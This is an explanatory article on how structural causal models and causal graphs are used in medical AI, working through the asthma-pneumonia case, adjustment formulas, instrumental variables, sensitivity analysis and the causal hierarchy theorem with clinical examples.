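# Structural causal models in medical AI: how causal graphs of clinical data and diagnosis are used to justify interventions

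## Clinical data described as causes and effects

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations that gives each variable in a system as a function of its direct causes and an unobserved noise term, which stands for every influence the model leaves out. A causal graph is the model's diagram, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and no cycles. Much of the theory comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who began publishing it in the 1990s. In medicine, the variables include a patient's age, a disease, a scan, a drug and survival, and the equations are used to work out what would change if someone acted on one of them. Much of medical AI learns from records of ordinary care, which are not enough by themselves to determine this because they show how patients fared under the decisions doctors were already making.

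### The asthma rule

The standard example comes from a 1990s pneumonia project, whose researchers wanted to know which patients could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, 1997) fitted eight kinds of model to the records of 14,199 adult inpatients from 78 American hospitals. The models predicted death in hospital from up to 46 findings recorded early in the stay, including age, temperature, blood tests and a history of asthma. The predictions were good. About 11% of all patients died, but among the roughly 30% whom a model rated most likely to live, fewer than 1.5% died.

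One method in the project produced readable rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes one such rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. A doctor who sent these patients home because of the rule would have deprived them of the care that had lowered their risk.

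The project also had a neural network that beat logistic regression on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived.) The team still decided not to use the network on patients. They knew ways to remove the asthma pattern, but they worried that the network might have learned other patterns that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer, readable model to the 14,199 records, the asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care.

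A little arithmetic shows where the danger lies. Suppose care is either intensive or ordinary. Then

P(death | asthma) = P(death | asthma, intensive) × P(intensive | asthma) + P(death | asthma, ordinary) × P(ordinary | asthma)

A model trained on the records estimates the left-hand side. But P(intensive | asthma) describes what hospitals did in the late 1980s, and a new admission policy would change it without changing the model's estimate. Someone deciding where to treat a patient with asthma needs to know the death rate under each kind of care. Cooper and colleagues recognized this problem. They stated explicitly that their plan assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and added that any such model would eventually need testing as a decision aid.

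Jonathan Richens, who worked on diagnostic models at Babylon Health, discussed the case in a 2021 interview, *Causality in digital medicine*. He argued that the algorithms had made no error and that people had confused a causal task, finding the best action for a patient, with an associative one, predicting the patient's risk.

The intensive-care explanation is expert judgment. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors said after considering the rule that asthmatics had *probably* gone straight to hospital or intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, offers another explanation, that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. None of the 46 findings recorded what care a patient received or how long the patient had waited, so the models' inputs provided no way to distinguish these explanations.

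### A graph with six variables

Six variables are enough to write a situation like this as an SCM. Take patients with a suspected lung disease.

| Variable | Direct causes | Reason for the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Age (A) | none in the graph | |
| Disease severity (D) | A | Older patients tend to fall more seriously ill |
| Scan (S) | A, D | Ageing and disease both alter the lungs |
| Recorded label (L) | S | A radiologist reads the scan and writes down a finding |
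| Treatment (T) | A, D, L | The doctor weighs the patient's age, condition and record |
| Outcome (Y) | A, D, T | All three affect survival |

Each row is an equation. The row for treatment is T = f(A, D, L, U), where the noise term U covers everything else that affects the decision, such as which doctor was on duty or whether a bed was free. A complete SCM also has a probability distribution over the noise terms. Given a patient's noise values, the equations determine every other variable for that patient, so the model needs probability only because those values are unknown.

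Most of this graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, a point Pearl (2018) makes about graphs in general in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. The missing arrow from label to outcome means that a word in the record can help or harm a patient only through treatment, which seems a safe assumption. The missing arrow from age to label means that the radiologist's reading does not depend on knowing the patient's age, which is much easier to doubt. Many authors also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, so no unrecorded factor may influence two variables at once. Frailty that the doctor notices but never writes down would break this assumption by influencing both treatment and outcome. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) points out that arrows give neither the size nor the timing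 of an effect, and that reading them causally requires a further assumption about how interventions alter the mechanisms.

In this graph, disease severity is a confounder of treatment and outcome because it causes both. Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively and sicker patients die more often, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even when the treatment helps. Treatment is a mediator between label and outcome because the label affects the outcome through it. The scan is a collider because age and severity both affect it. Among patients whose scans look equally bad, age and severity gain an extra association, because age may explain part of what an older patient's scan shows, while disease must explain nearly all of what a younger patient's scan shows.

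Associations run along paths, which are chains of arrows followed in either direction. A path without a collider is open, and conditioning on a confounder or mediator along it blocks it. A path with a collider is blocked, but conditioning on the collider or one of its effects can open it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) illustrate this in *Causality matters in medical imaging* with the example of sunlight, which damages skin cells and so causes cancer. Sunlight also raises vitamin D, which makes it a confounder of vitamin D and cell damage. Genetic predisposition also damages cells, so cell damage is a collider of sunlight and genes. On this graph, a person's vitamin D level predicts skin damage, but taking vitamin D supplements would not affect the damage.

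Selecting patients for a dataset is a form of conditioning. Everyone in the pneumonia database was an inpatient, and admission plausibly depends on both asthma and severity. If hospitals admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but admitted other people only when their pneumonia was severe, asthmatic inpatients would have milder disease on average and would die less often for that reason too. Adjusting for the vital signs and blood tests among the 46 findings would correct for this only to the extent that they capture severity.

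The literature uses these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019) calls the level of care in the asthma case a confounder, but by the doctors' account asthma led to intensive care and intensive care to survival, which makes care a mediator. The link between asthma and survival is then a real effect of asthma in hospitals as they then ran, rather than the spurious link that confounding would produce. Asthma raised the risk of death directly but lowered it by more through care. (Richens does call this a path-specific effect in the 2021 interview.) Even knowing what asthma causes is therefore not enough to predict what sending an asthmatic patient home would cause.

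*From Signals to Causes* (2026) lists scanner type as a confounder because it affects the image without altering the disease. But that effect alone only makes scanner type a cause of the image. It misleads a model when it is also associated with the disease, for example when a hospital sends its sickest patients to one machine.

### Disease, label and output

"Diagnosis" can mean the disease a patient has, the label somebody recorded, or the output of a model. The graph above represents the disease and the label as separate variables, D and L. The model's output would be another variable, computed from the scan, and it has no effect on the patient until a doctor acts on it. *A Causal Inference Approach for Evaluating Diagnostic Tests and AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) presents an SCM for this situation, in which the test result is one input to the treatment decision and the outcome is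 a separate variable downstream.

Castro and colleagues use skin lesions to separate disease from label. A biopsy result depends on the tissue and is a good stand-in for the disease, whereas doctors assign the labels "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant" by looking at the image. To distinguish the two, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label, which it might for the visual label but would not for the biopsy. A model trained on visual labels therefore learns to reproduce the doctors' judgments, including their mistakes. A model trained on biopsy results instead predicts a cause, the disease, from its effect, the image (anticausal prediction), and this calls for different training methods.

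"Diagnosis" can mean a clinician's judgment or the disease itself, and the two are easy to confuse. *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* (Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues, 2022) draws a graph for Alzheimer's disease with three variables: age, brain scan and diagnosis. It describes the diagnosis as a clinician's judgment that takes images into account, but then treats it as the disease that changes the brain. The judgment is partly an effect of the scan, while the disease is a cause of what the scan shows, so a single node cannot represent both without creating a cycle. The paper's results do reflect the arrow from age to scan. Its neural network, trained to detect Alzheimer's from scans, was less accurate on healthy people aged 80 to 90, whose brains had changed through ageing alone.

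The pneumonia records are easy to misread in similar ways. Cooper and colleagues counted anyone the hospital discharged or transferred as alive, so a patient who went home and died the following week would appear as a survivor. A zero in a blood test's column meant either a normal result or no recorded result.

### Observing and acting

Observing T=1 picks out the patients who happened to get the treatment. The notation do(T=1) means that someone from outside sets T to 1, regardless of its usual causes. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as replacing the equation for T with the constant 1 while leaving the other equations and the distribution of the noise unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into T and keeps the arrows out of it.

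The definition works only if replacing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this condition autonomy for equations and modularity for graphs. It can fail in a hospital. If every pneumonia patient goes to intensive care, the nurses have less time for each, so the equation for survival changes too.

Bareinboim and colleagues use an invented drug to show how far observing and acting can differ. A quarter of the population has an unrecorded natural resistance to the disease. Resistant people usually have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. All resistant people who take the drug live, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without it, 70% of resistant people and 30% of the others live.

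If everybody in this population took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3). Yet in the records, 74% of the people who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. The comparison reverses because 74% of the people who took the drug were resistant, compared with 25% of the population. Here the recorded blood pressures are enough to recover these two survival rates, using an adjustment formula that is valid only for some graphs.

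### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. For the patients with suspected lung disease they might be:

- **Association**, P(Y | S=s): how likely is death among patients whose scans look like this one?
- **Intervention**, P(Y | do(T=1)): what share of patients would die if hospitals treated all of them intensively?
- **Counterfactual**, P(Y would have been "alive" under T=1 | T=0, Y="dead"): this patient did not get intensive treatment and died; would she have lived with it?

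Researchers generally cannot answer a higher-level question with lower-level data, however much they have. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses this scheme. It places ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from examples, at the level of association. It places multi-armed bandits, algorithms that learn by trying out actions, at the level of intervention.

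A fully specified SCM can be used to answer a counterfactual question in three steps. The example here is a patient who did not get the invented drug and died.

1. **Infer the noise terms.** The example has four yes-or-no noise variables and therefore sixteen possible settings, of which four fit this patient. Together they put the probability that the patient was resistant at 2.2%, down from 25%, because most resistant people either got the drug or lived without it.
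2. **Change the equation.** Replace the doctors' prescribing rule with the constant "gets the drug".
3. **Recompute.** Run the altered equations with the noise terms as inferred in the first step. Only resistant people survive the drug, so the probability that it would have saved this patient is 2.2%.

The interventional figure of 25% is right for a person picked at random from the population, but it would overstate this patient's chance of rescue more than tenfold.

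No trial could have produced the 2.2%. Even a perfect trial would show only 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it. Those figures are consistent with a drug that saves nobody who would otherwise have died, and equally consistent with one that saves 25% of all patients and kills another 40%. In the example as built, the drug saves 7.5%. Wang and colleagues explain that, in general, the answer depends on how a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related, and no one can observe both in the same patient. A counterfactual claim about a patient therefore depends on the form of the equations as well as on the arrows, and it needs stronger assumptions, often ones that no data can test.

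### Three uses of the word "intervention"

In the literature on medical AI, "intervention" refers to three different acts, each of which needs its own justification. The responses to the asthma rule include all three.

The simplest intervention is treating a patient, as when Sanchez and colleagues ask how a drug would change someone's later cognitive score. Justifying a treatment requires an estimate of outcomes under do(T=t), which depends on demanding assumptions. *CaMeWM* (2026), which describes a model that generates follow-up scans of tumours under different treatments, lists several. One patient's treatment must not alter another's course. Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would respond, and each patient must have had some chance of receiving every treatment. The adjustment may use only what was measured before treatment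 began. The pneumonia database doesn't meet the requirement that patients have some chance of every treatment, because it contained no patients treated at home. No analysis of those records alone could therefore estimate the risk of dying there.

Researchers also intervene on data. Caruana and colleagues mention three ways to do this for asthma: retrain the network without the asthmatic patients, delete the asthma column, or recode every asthmatic as having died. None is very satisfying. A model trained without asthmatics has no examples on which to base predictions for them. Deleting the column leaves wheezing and chronic lung disease among the findings, and they may carry some of the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues admit that recoding conflates care with death. Researchers could justify a change of this kind with an account of how the dataset came about and how its patients differ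 from those the model will be used on. Castro and colleagues use causal graphs for this purpose when they discuss collecting, annotating and preprocessing images.

The remaining option is to change how a model computes its answer. In the logistic regression from the pneumonia project, the team could reset the weight on asthma from negative to zero or to a positive number. Richens and colleagues leave their disease model as it is and change the query, asking which symptoms would vanish if a disease were set to absent. *Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) goes further and builds an SCM of image regions, findings, symptoms and diagnoses into the system. Such changes require evidence that the new computation gives better answers on cases where the truth is known, and they do not estimate what a treatment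 does. A positive weight on asthma would probably have made the pneumonia model safer to use, but its size would have come from a doctor's judgment, because the records included no asthmatics treated at home from which to estimate it.

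## What can be proved about interventions from a causal graph

The pneumonia database contained no patients treated at home, so no formula could calculate their risk from it. In many other datasets, similar patients received different treatments, and a causal graph can be enough to calculate from the records what would happen if doctors treated everyone. Showing that such a calculation exists for a given graph is called identification. If the graph is right, the formula holds for every SCM with that graph, whatever its equations.

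### Back-door adjustment

A back-door path runs between treatment and outcome and starts with an arrow into the treatment, as in treatment ← severity → death. An open back-door path creates an association that the treatment did not cause. Pearl's back-door criterion, from 1993, gives two conditions under which adjusting for a set of variables Z removes all such associations:

1. Z contains nothing that the treatment affects, directly or indirectly.
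2. Z blocks every back-door path.

In the six-variable graph of the previous section, age and disease severity together meet both conditions. They also block the longer paths through the scan and the label, so an analyst who has recorded age and severity does not need to adjust for the scan or the label. Adjusting for the scan and the label without severity leaves the path treatment ← severity → outcome open. The first condition rules out adjusting for variables such as a patient's oxygen level the morning after treatment. If the treatment works by raising oxygen, comparing patients with equal oxygen hides part of the benefit.

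The adjustment formula follows in three steps. Let Z be severity, and suppose it is the only confounder.

1. Split the patients by severity: P(Y | do(T)) = Σz P(Y | do(T), z) P(z | do(T)). This is ordinary probability.
2. Treatment cannot change how ill a patient was beforehand, so P(z | do(T)) = P(z).
3. Among equally ill patients no back-door path is open, so those whose doctors chose the treatment die at the same rate as they would if someone had imposed it: P(Y | do(T), z) = P(Y | T, z).

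Putting these together gives

P(Y | do(T)) = Σz P(Y | T, z) P(z)

The death rate among treated patients is an average of their death rates at each level of severity z, weighted by P(z | T). Back-door adjustment uses P(z) as the weight instead, which replaces the mix of severe and mild cases among the treated with the mix in the whole population.

In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 40% are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

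| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 320 | 96 (30%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Mild (600) | 120 | 6 (5%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 440 | 102 (23.2%) | 560 | 80 (14.3%) |

Treated patients die less often in both severity groups and more often overall, because 73% of them are severe, compared with 14% of the untreated. The formula gives both groups the population's mix:

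- Treat everyone: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%
- Treat no one: 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%

Treatment therefore lowers the death rate by 7 percentage points, although in the raw comparison the rate was 8.9 points higher among treated patients. The benefit is slightly larger for the 440 patients who received treatment. Without it, 31.8% of them would have died, so treatment prevented 8.6 deaths per 100 patients.

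The reasoning so far assumes that the percentages are known. Percentages estimated from a finite sample have error, which depends on how the data arose. Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, derive intervals for effects that meet the back-door criterion. The intervals widen when earlier results influence later treatment decisions, for example when a hospital changes its treatments as it learns which ones work.

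### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment can identify a treatment's effect on an outcome when the confounder is unmeasured but a mediator M, a variable through which the treatment acts, is measured. The treatment must affect the outcome only through M, no back-door path between the treatment and M can be open, and the treatment must block every back-door path between M and the outcome.

The method estimates two effects and chains them together. The effect of treatment on M needs no adjustment. The effect of M on the outcome needs adjustment for treatment, which closes the path M ← treatment ← hidden confounder → outcome. The result is

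P(Y | do(T=t)) = Σm P(m | t) Σt′ P(Y | m, t′) P(t′)

where t′ runs over both treatment options, whichever one the patient got.

Suppose specialist ambulances carry 60% of a city's stroke patients and give 80% of them a clot-dissolving drug quickly, while ordinary ambulances do so for 30% of theirs. Among specialist-ambulance patients, 20% end up seriously disabled after prompt treatment and 30% after delayed treatment. The figures for ordinary-ambulance patients are 10% and 20%, because they were less ill in ways that nobody recorded. Overall, 22% of specialist-ambulance patients end up seriously disabled, compared with 17% of ordinary-ambulance patients. But within each group, prompt treatment lowers the rate by 10 percentage points. Averaged across both groups, weighted by the size of each group, the rate is 16% with prompt treatment and 26% with delayed treatment. Sending everyone a specialist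 ambulance would therefore leave 18% seriously disabled (0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 26%), while sending everyone an ordinary one would leave 23%.

*The Effect of Mobile Stroke Unit Care on Functional Outcomes* (2023) reports a reversal of this kind in data from 768 patients in Berlin. Dispatchers had sent each of them a mobile stroke unit, an ambulance that can start stroke treatment on the spot, but 180 got only conventional care because the unit was cancelled. Patients whom the unit treated had 1.7 times the odds of a worse disability score three months later. After front-door adjustment, with the time from dispatch to clot-dissolving treatment as the mediator, the odds ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.96), which favours the unit.

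That result assumes that the unit's whole effect comes through the time to treatment. If the crew also helped in another way, such as by choosing a better hospital, the first condition fails. The second and third conditions are also hard to meet, because a patient's state can affect both how fast treatment starts and how well it works. The Berlin researchers adjusted for measured factors of this kind. Mediators that satisfy all three conditions are hard to find, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* describes the front-door approach as rarely used.

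### Instrumental variables

An instrumental variable is another way to deal with an unmeasured confounder. Walker, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) give three conditions in *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*. The instrument must be associated with the treatment, share no uncontrolled cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment.

Their main clinical example is a doctor's prescribing habits. Drug companies marketed COX-2 inhibitors as gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, so doctors gave them to patients already at high risk of stomach complications. In patient records, people on these drugs had more complications than people on older painkillers, and adjusting for the recorded risk factors did not fully remove the difference. But doctors also differ in which painkiller they prefer to prescribe. If a doctor's preference is unrelated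 to how ill the next patient is, it works somewhat like random assignment. Preference isn't recorded, so researchers usually use what the doctor prescribed to earlier patients as a proxy.

The simplest estimate divides the difference in complication rates by the difference in prescribing rates. Suppose doctors who last prescribed a COX-2 inhibitor give one to 70% of their next patients, while other doctors give one to 40%. Complications occur in 5.0% of all the next patients in the first group and 5.6% in the second. Prescribing differs by 30 percentage points and complications by 0.6, so the drug is estimated to lower the complication rate by 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 percentage points.

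The three conditions alone give only upper and lower bounds on the effect, which Walker and colleagues call typically very wide. Estimating a single number requires a fourth assumption. One option is that the drug has the same effect on everyone, which is implausible for a yes-or-no outcome. Another is monotonicity, which means that no patient is less likely to get the drug from a doctor who favours it than from one who does not. Under monotonicity, the ratio applies to patients whose treatment depended on which doctor they saw, and it may not hold for others. Surveys of doctors suggest that monotonicity is also too strict an assumption, because doctors' decisions vary in too many ways.

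Researchers can check the first condition directly in the data, but they have to argue for the other two, and each common instrument has a known weakness. Doctors who favour newer drugs may also practise differently in other ways, and distance to a hospital is correlated with income. Walker and colleagues warn that when the conditions fail, the estimate can be more biased than one from ordinary adjustment.

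*Does treatment of adolescent depression reduce risk of later psychosis* uses differences in antidepressant prescribing between Finnish hospital districts as its instrument. Finns go to the district where they live, so the severity of their depression does not determine where they get care. For each patient, the researchers calculated the district's average dose without that patient's own prescriptions, so that the patient's illness could not affect the instrument. A district that prescribes more may also have better or worse psychiatric services in general, which would violate the third condition. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* compares two classes of diabetes drug, using each British provider's previous prescription as the instrument. It excludes every provider's first patient because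 there is no earlier prescription to use. Neural networks can also learn instruments from data, but those instruments must meet the same conditions.

### What the do-calculus adds

Back-door and front-door adjustment are both special cases of Pearl's do-calculus, which consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(...). Each rule comes with a test: delete certain arrows from the graph, then see whether the remaining paths between two variables are blocked. Roughly:

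1. An analyst may drop or add an observation that carries no further information about the outcome once the interventions are in place.
2. An analyst may replace do(Z=z) with the observation Z=z if every back-door path from Z to the outcome is blocked.
3. An analyst may drop do(Z=z) if setting Z has no effect on the outcome.

The derivation of the adjustment formula used two of these rules. Step 2 applied rule 3 to the effect of treatment on severity, and step 3 applied rule 2.

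The rules also solve problems that neither adjustment can. Bareinboim and colleagues give the "napkin" graph, W → Z → T → Y, where one hidden factor affects both W and T and another affects both W and Y. Adjusting for W opens a path between the two hidden factors, and leaving W out also leaves a back-door path open. There is no mediator between T and Y to use either. Pearl recalled trying all his favourite shortcuts on this graph without success until Bareinboim suggested the do-calculus. The trick is to imagine setting Z first. Back-door adjustment for W gives the joint effect of Z on T and Y, and dividing by the effect of Z on T alone gives

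P(y | do(t)) = Σw P(y, t | z, w) P(w) / Σw P(t | z, w) P(w)

Nobody would guess this formula by looking at the records.

*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) gives methods that are complete, meaning that if they fail to identify an effect, no other method can identify it from the same graph and kind of data. In that case, at least two SCMs fit the graph and the data but imply different effects, so the researcher needs a new measurement, a further assumption or an experiment. Simpler criteria are still useful because people can check them by eye, and mathematicians are still improving them. Wu and Robeva (2026) found weaker graphical conditions under which the front-door formula is valid. When they began, the necessary and sufficient conditions were an open question.

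### Conditions for using the formula on patients

Applying back-door adjustment to a real hospital takes three conditions that epidemiologists usually state without a graph.

**Exchangeability** means that, within each level of Z, treated and untreated patients would have fared equally well under the same treatment. It holds if the graph is right and Z satisfies the back-door criterion. Nobody can confirm it from the records, because they don't show how the treated patients would have done without treatment.

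**Overlap** means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. In the example, doctors left 80 severe patients untreated. If they had treated all 400, there would be no death rate for untreated severe patients, and the formula could not be computed. Overlap is the condition that can best be checked against data, though checking gets harder as variables are added. Twenty yes-or-no variables define more than a million kinds of patient, and most hospitals will have seen no patients of most of these kinds. Analysts then fill the gaps with guesses from a statistical model.

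The third condition is a **well-defined treatment**. "Treated" might cover two drugs at several doses, begun on the first day for some patients and the fifth for others. The formula then averages over the mixture the hospital used, so another hospital could follow the advice to "treat" and get a different result. Records that include doses and times can reveal some of this variation, but judging whether the rest matters requires medical knowledge.

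### When severity is missing from the records

If the hospital had not recorded severity, the analyst would have only the bottom row of the table, which shows 102 deaths among 440 treated patients and 80 deaths among 560 untreated patients.

If all 1,000 patients got the treatment, the 102 treated patients who died would still die. The 560 untreated patients might all survive or all die, so the death rate would be between 10.2% and 66.2%. If no one got the treatment, the 80 untreated patients who died would still die, and the 440 treated patients might all survive or all die, so the death rate would be between 8.0% and 52.0%. The effect of treating everyone rather than no one is therefore between −41.8 and +58.2 percentage points on the death rate.

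In the most favourable case, treatment saved all 338 treated patients who lived and would have saved all 80 untreated patients who died. In the least favourable case, it killed all 102 treated patients who died and would have killed all 480 untreated patients who lived. Neither case is believable, but the records don't rule them out.

Without any data, the effect of a yes-or-no treatment on a yes-or-no outcome could be anywhere from −100 to +100 percentage points. Observational records alone always narrow this range to a width of 100 points, but the narrower range always includes zero, so they cannot prove that the treatment helps, however many patients they cover.

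*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) gives bounds that also work for outcomes with no upper limit and for groups of patients with particular characteristics. Users of the method don't need an instrument and don't have to guess how strong the confounding is. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, however, the range above cannot be narrowed without extra information or assumptions.

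### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst allows that a hidden confounder may exist and works out how strong it would have to be to overturn the result.

Sensitivity analysis began with the debate over smoking. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that, to explain the association, such a gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which they thought implausible. Zhang and Small (2026) note in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* that geneticists later found variants that affect both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had suggested. But people with two copies had only 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer at the same level of smoking, far too little to explain the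 association.

Zhang and Small recommend a check that requires only a published confidence interval. The reader takes the end of the interval nearest to no effect and asks whether the treated and untreated groups could have differed by that much even without treatment. In the severity example (leaving sampling error aside), the death rate was 8.9 points higher among treated patients. Without treatment, 31.8% of them would have died, against 14.3% of the others. Subtracting this 17.5-point gap turns the apparent harm into a benefit of 8.6 points. An analyst without severity data doesn't know the size of the gap and has to ask a doctor whether one that large is believable.

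The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, turns the question into a single number. It is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden confounder would need with both treatment and outcome, beyond the variables already adjusted for, to explain away the whole observed association. If the confounder's risk ratios are a with treatment and b with outcome, it can shrink an observed risk ratio by a factor of at most ab / (a + b − 1). Setting a = b and solving gives, for a risk ratio RR above 1,

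E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the example RR is 23.2 / 14.3 = 1.62, so E is 2.63. Severity's associations with treatment and death are both much stronger than that, since severe illness is 5.1 times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones and multiplies the risk of death by 4 to 6. A confounder whose two associations were exactly 2.63 could at most reduce the apparent effect to zero, and reversing the effect would require stronger confounding.

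*Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) applies the E-value to data from the Framingham study. It estimates a risk ratio of 1.317 for blood pressure and heart disease, which gives an E-value of 1.96. The paper also gives an E-value of 2.18 for the end of the confidence interval. This looks like a mistake, because the end nearest to no effect takes less confounding to explain away, so its E-value must be below 1.96. The paper argues that none of the measured risk factors confounds as strongly as 1.96. This is somewhat reassuring, but an unmeasured factor could confound more strongly than the measured ones.

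How much a large effect should reassure us about hidden factors depends on what the study measured. Zhang and Small recount how Ewan Cameron and the chemist Linus Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 similar patients who did not. The vitamin group lived about 210 days on average and the others about 50. Hidden factors would have had to add 100 days of life to explain away even the low end of the confidence interval. But Cameron and Pauling had not adjusted for the stage of the disease or where it had spread, and a reviewer at the National Cancer Institute found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin group terminal much earlier in their illness. Randomized trials later found no benefit from vitamin C.

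The opposite case is a study of caffeine in pregnancy. Women who consumed a moderate amount each day had 2.3 times the risk of a baby with low birth weight, even after the study adjusted for smoking and alcohol. The confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.2, so on Zhang and Small's check a difference of 1.1 times would have been enough to undo the finding. A later trial asked heavy coffee drinkers to switch to decaffeinated coffee and found no effect on birth weight.

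*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes several other ways to express the strength of hidden confounding, including a limit on how far the odds of treatment may differ between two patients with the same records. In the severity example, those odds are 4 to 1 for a severe patient and 1 to 4 for a mild one, a sixteenfold difference. Long hospital stays complicate the analysis because today's treatment affects tomorrow's condition, which affects tomorrow's treatment. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to each stage of follow-up, since a result may be more sensitive to hidden confounding in some periods than in others.

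### Hidden confounding in intensive care

In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026), Plečko, Okanović and colleagues estimated the effect of mechanical ventilation on deaths in three large intensive-care databases, the kind of records that medical AI learns from. They used back-door adjustment for age, sex, a standard severity score and various physiological measurements. In all three databases, ventilation appeared to cause a clear rise in the death rate among the patients who received it. Because doctors ventilate people who cannot breathe adequately, Plečko and colleagues regard this result as a near-certain sign of unobserved confounding. Their conclusion depends on medical knowledge, since records of a treatment that really did kill patients could look the same.

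The proposed remedy is to show doctors two patients who look alike in the records, only one of whom got ventilation, and ask why. A confounder has to influence the treatment decision, so whoever made the decision must have had access to it. Comparing two patients should be easier for doctors than listing everything they failed to write down, which is hopeless.

The first test on real data replaced doctors with a language model trained to predict ventilation from measurements and clinical notes. For 2,000 matched pairs, the researchers deleted each condition mentioned only in the ventilated patient's notes, and kept it as a candidate if the deletion lowered the predicted chance of ventilation by more than one percentage point. The twenty most frequent candidates included pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and collapsed lung, and the researchers judged seventeen of the twenty clinically plausible.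 Adding those conditions to the adjustment did not change the estimate by a statistically significant amount, and ventilation still appeared to increase the risk of death.

Plečko and colleagues suspect that the problem is the notes, which mention even highly relevant conditions for only a minority of patients. To see how much an imperfect record can matter, suppose that in the severity example a nurse's flag replaces the severity column and is right for 80% of severe patients and 80% of mild ones. Adjusting for the flag gives a death rate of 20.7% if all are treated and 16.0% if none are. The apparent harm shrinks from 8.9 points to 4.7, but the estimate still has the wrong sign.

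Two imperfect records of a hidden confounder, called proxies, can sometimes identify a treatment's effect when one is not enough. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes how an analyst with suitable proxies can rewrite the adjustment formula using only observed quantities. One proxy must have no effect of its own on the outcome, the treatment must not affect the other, and together they must carry enough information about the confounder. The paper extends the idea to front-door graphs in which a hidden factor also affects the mediator. The proxy conditions are again assumptions about missing arrows, and someone has to defend them for the particular hospital.

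### The causal hierarchy theorem

Every method so far has needed a causal assumption from outside the data. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, explains why. If an SCM is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs, the probability is zero that data from one of Pearl's three levels will settle all questions at a higher level. The proof also shows that observational data never settle all questions about interventions, because for every SCM there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but gives different answers about interventions.

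A rival model is easy to build for the severity example, even with severity recorded. Its hidden variable is a patient record drawn at random from the 1,000, which sets severity, treatment and survival to the values in that record. This model reproduces every number in the table, but treatment has no effect in it, so 18.2% of patients die whether the hospital treats everyone or no one. A doctor would immediately reject the model on the basis of medical knowledge.

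A correct graph rules out many rival models, but sometimes not enough to determine an intervention's effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two SCMs with the same observational data and the same graph, in which a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden factor affects both. The probability of the outcome under do(T=1) is 62.5% in one and 25% in the other. Causal conclusions can still be drawn from records, but the theorem means that they need assumptions, and a graph is one way to state them.

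Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that a statistician's prior guess about a death rate matters less as data accumulate, whereas a causal assumption matters just as much with a million patients as with a hundred. A review on a statistics blog, *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general tool but strongly agrees with Pearl that arrows are qualitative statements and that statistics supplies the quantities.

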